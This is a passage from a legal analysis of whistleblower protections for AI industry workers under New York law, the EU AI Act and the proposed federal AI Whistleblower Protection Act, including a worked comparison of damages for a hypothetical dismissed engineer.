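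Under the New York law, a court can order reinstatement or front pay, lost wages and benefits, other pay and legal fees for a worker. It can add a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. The worker normally has to try to tell her employer before she goes to a public body, with exceptions for imminent danger and some other cases. AI workers can report through the New York attorney general's confidential portal, but it doesn't pay them.

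In the European Union, the AI Act extends the whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. An engineer in Paris who revealed a falsified evaluation would therefore have a good claim to protection, with the burden of proof on the developer and full compensation under French law. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of European rules without breaking them, which may help when a developer exploits a loophole. It would not cover a danger that the rules do not address at all.

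An engineer in San Francisco could send the same evidence to the EU's AI Office, which has a channel for whistleblowers, but this would probably not help her recover lost pay. Although developers test and sell their models internationally, most employment rights depend on where a person works, so a European court would rarely have power over a dismissal in California.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

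Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that Congress has passed separate whistleblower laws for nuclear energy, airlines and other industries. Members of Congress have proposed a similar law for AI, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which borrows the airline law's standards of proof. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or a suitable person inside the company.

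Under the bill, a worker who wins her case would get her job back with her old seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include legal costs. A court could also order any other appropriate remedy. Her employer could not use a contract to take away these rights or force her into private arbitration. The bill covers violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. As Legal 500 points out, the bill offers no reward for the information itself.

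The bill was still pending in November 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley had tried to pass it in late September by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the House version had been in committee since May 2025 without a markup, the session in which members debate and amend a bill. A larger package that includes support for AI whistleblowers had not received a markup either. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

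#### When is a danger covered?

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but criticise its phrase about failing to respond appropriately. They say that no federal whistleblower law uses similar language and that a worker would have to prove both the danger and the poor response. A developer could set up a committee the day after the engineer's report and then claim to have responded.

This somewhat overstates the problem, because the bill protects a worker who reasonably believes she is reporting a violation. The engineer would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. But the phrase creates a different problem for the first person to notice a danger. When she tells her manager, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so it is unclear what failure she is reporting. The bill could leave her unprotected for doing what a responsible employee should do. Removing the phrase, as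 Gitau and colleagues recommend, would solve both problems.

They also object that the bill covers violations of federal law but not state law. States have passed most AI safety rules, so a worker who reported a violation of SB 53 would have federal protection only if she could also point to a substantial danger or a violation of federal law.

#### Who is left out?

Independent evaluators often test a developer's model before its release under an unpaid partnership. Suppose an evaluator finds that the developer has reported her results selectively, and the developer persuades her employer to dismiss her. The bill may not protect her, because she is neither the developer's employee nor its contractor. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone to whom a developer gives access to a private system under a written agreement, and would forbid retaliation by any company that can influence that person's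 work through a contract. The same reasoning underlies the rules that let employees of federal contractors report wrongdoing even though the government does not employ them.

Back pay cannot restore a worker's right to live in the United States. An engineer whose visa depends on her employer may have to leave the country long before she wins her case. Gitau and colleagues suggest giving such workers permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending. A worker about to lose her job could then gain up to two years by filing a false complaint. The proposal limits this risk by requiring documents that show both the disclosure and what the employer did afterwards.

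The bill does not protect people who go to the press. Gitau and colleagues would extend it to public disclosures if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. Without such a rule, Daniel Kokotajlo could have lost any protection for what he told the New York Times.

The bill might not cover his refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. The Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025) warned when it introduced the bill that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage AI workers from speaking. But the bill prohibits retaliation for providing information or taking part in an investigation, and someone who declines to sign an agreement has not yet done either. A developer could argue that it may still cancel his shares. Gitau and colleagues would make it illegal to discourage protected reports, including through confidentiality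 or non-disparagement agreements. The SEC already enforces a similar rule, even if the agreement never silenced anyone.

#### Shares and deadlines

The bill does not specify whether shares count as back pay. Gitau and colleagues think the bill would probably let workers recover vested shares and include unvested ones in their damages, but they warn that the case law is unsettled. A court recently held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages.

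This uncertainty matters because AI workers receive so much of their pay in equity. According to the self-reported figures that Gitau and colleagues cite, the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57% is equity. If a court counted only the cash, back pay for a year without work would be between $240,000 and $312,000. Doubling would raise this to between $479,000 and $624,000, which would roughly make up for the missing equity. But it would not replace shares that the worker had built up in earlier years and then lost.

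Gitau and colleagues would include equity in the back pay that courts double. If this applied to the engineer's vested shares, she would receive $1 million for shares worth $500,000. That goes beyond compensation, and they defend it partly as a deterrent, arguing that a $600,000 award is too small to matter to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock for its staff. They also propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a developer with revenue of $5 billion. Fines seem a better way to deter a rich company than doubling the shares, which would pay the largest surplus to workers who already had the most equity.

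The bill's time limits may also be less generous than they look. Workers could sue in federal court up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after they learned the important facts. But they would first have to complain to the Labor Department and wait 180 days without a final decision. These complaints would follow the airline law's procedure, which gives workers 90 days to file. Unless Congress clarifies the text, a developer could argue that the engineer lost her chance to sue because she did not complain within 90 days. Sarbanes-Oxley avoids this problem by stating its own deadline for complaints.

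### How much the engineer would recover

Suppose a court rules in the engineer's favour two years after her dismissal. By then she has lost $300,000 in her year without work and $80,000 in the first year of her new job, so her back pay is $380,000. She expects to lose another $320,000 over the next four years. The developer also owes her the $500,000 in vested shares that it cancelled.

The table leaves out the $60,000 she spent on legal advice about her report because none of the laws clearly covers it. Courts order losing employers to pay for the retaliation case, but she would have needed this advice even if the developer had not dismissed her. The table also excludes interest, and its figures apply only if reinstatement is unworkable, the court awards front pay instead, and each law applies to her disclosure.

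| Law | Back pay | Front pay | Shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | $380,000 | $320,000 | $500,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Dodd-Frank Act | $760,000 | $320,000 | $0 | $1,080,000 |
| False Claims Act | $760,000 | $320,000 | $500,000 | $1,580,000 |
| SB 53 on its own | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| New York's general law | $380,000 | $320,000 | $500,000 | $1,200,000 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | $760,000 | $320,000 | $500,000 | $1,580,000 |

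Sarbanes-Oxley and New York's law would leave her short only the $60,000 for legal advice. Dodd-Frank would leave her $180,000 short, because it provides no damages beyond back pay and legal costs. She could still sue for the shares under her contract, and if she won them back, she would end up $320,000 ahead. SB 53 would cover none of her loss unless a court read a right to damages into it, so in California she would have to recover the whole amount under another law.

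The False Claims Act and the federal bill could pay her $1.58 million, which is $320,000 more than the $1.26 million she lost. That surplus is hard to justify as compensation if we ignore the risk that she would lose her case. If she had a 60% chance of winning when she decided whether to report, the award would have been worth $948,000 to her on average, which is less than her loss. The surplus also helps cover harm to her health, which the $1.26 million leaves out.

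The shares are the least certain part of these totals. If her contract lets the developer cancel vested shares for any reason, the developer may argue that she never had a secure right to them. She would reply that the developer canceled them because of her report, which makes the cancellation retaliation. If the court sided with the developer on this point, her award would fall to $700,000 under Sarbanes-Oxley, or to $1.08 million under the False Claims Act or the federal bill.

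The outcome changes much more if no law required the safety test. Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank would help her only if she reasonably believed that the developer had misled investors, and the False Claims Act would help only if the government might have been a victim. SB 53 would cover her if the danger was catastrophic or the developer had lied about its safety framework, but she would still need another basis for damages. New York's general law would cover her report of a substantial and specific danger to public safety even if the developer had broken no rule. She might therefore recover $1.2 million if she worked in New York but nothing for the same report in San Francisco.
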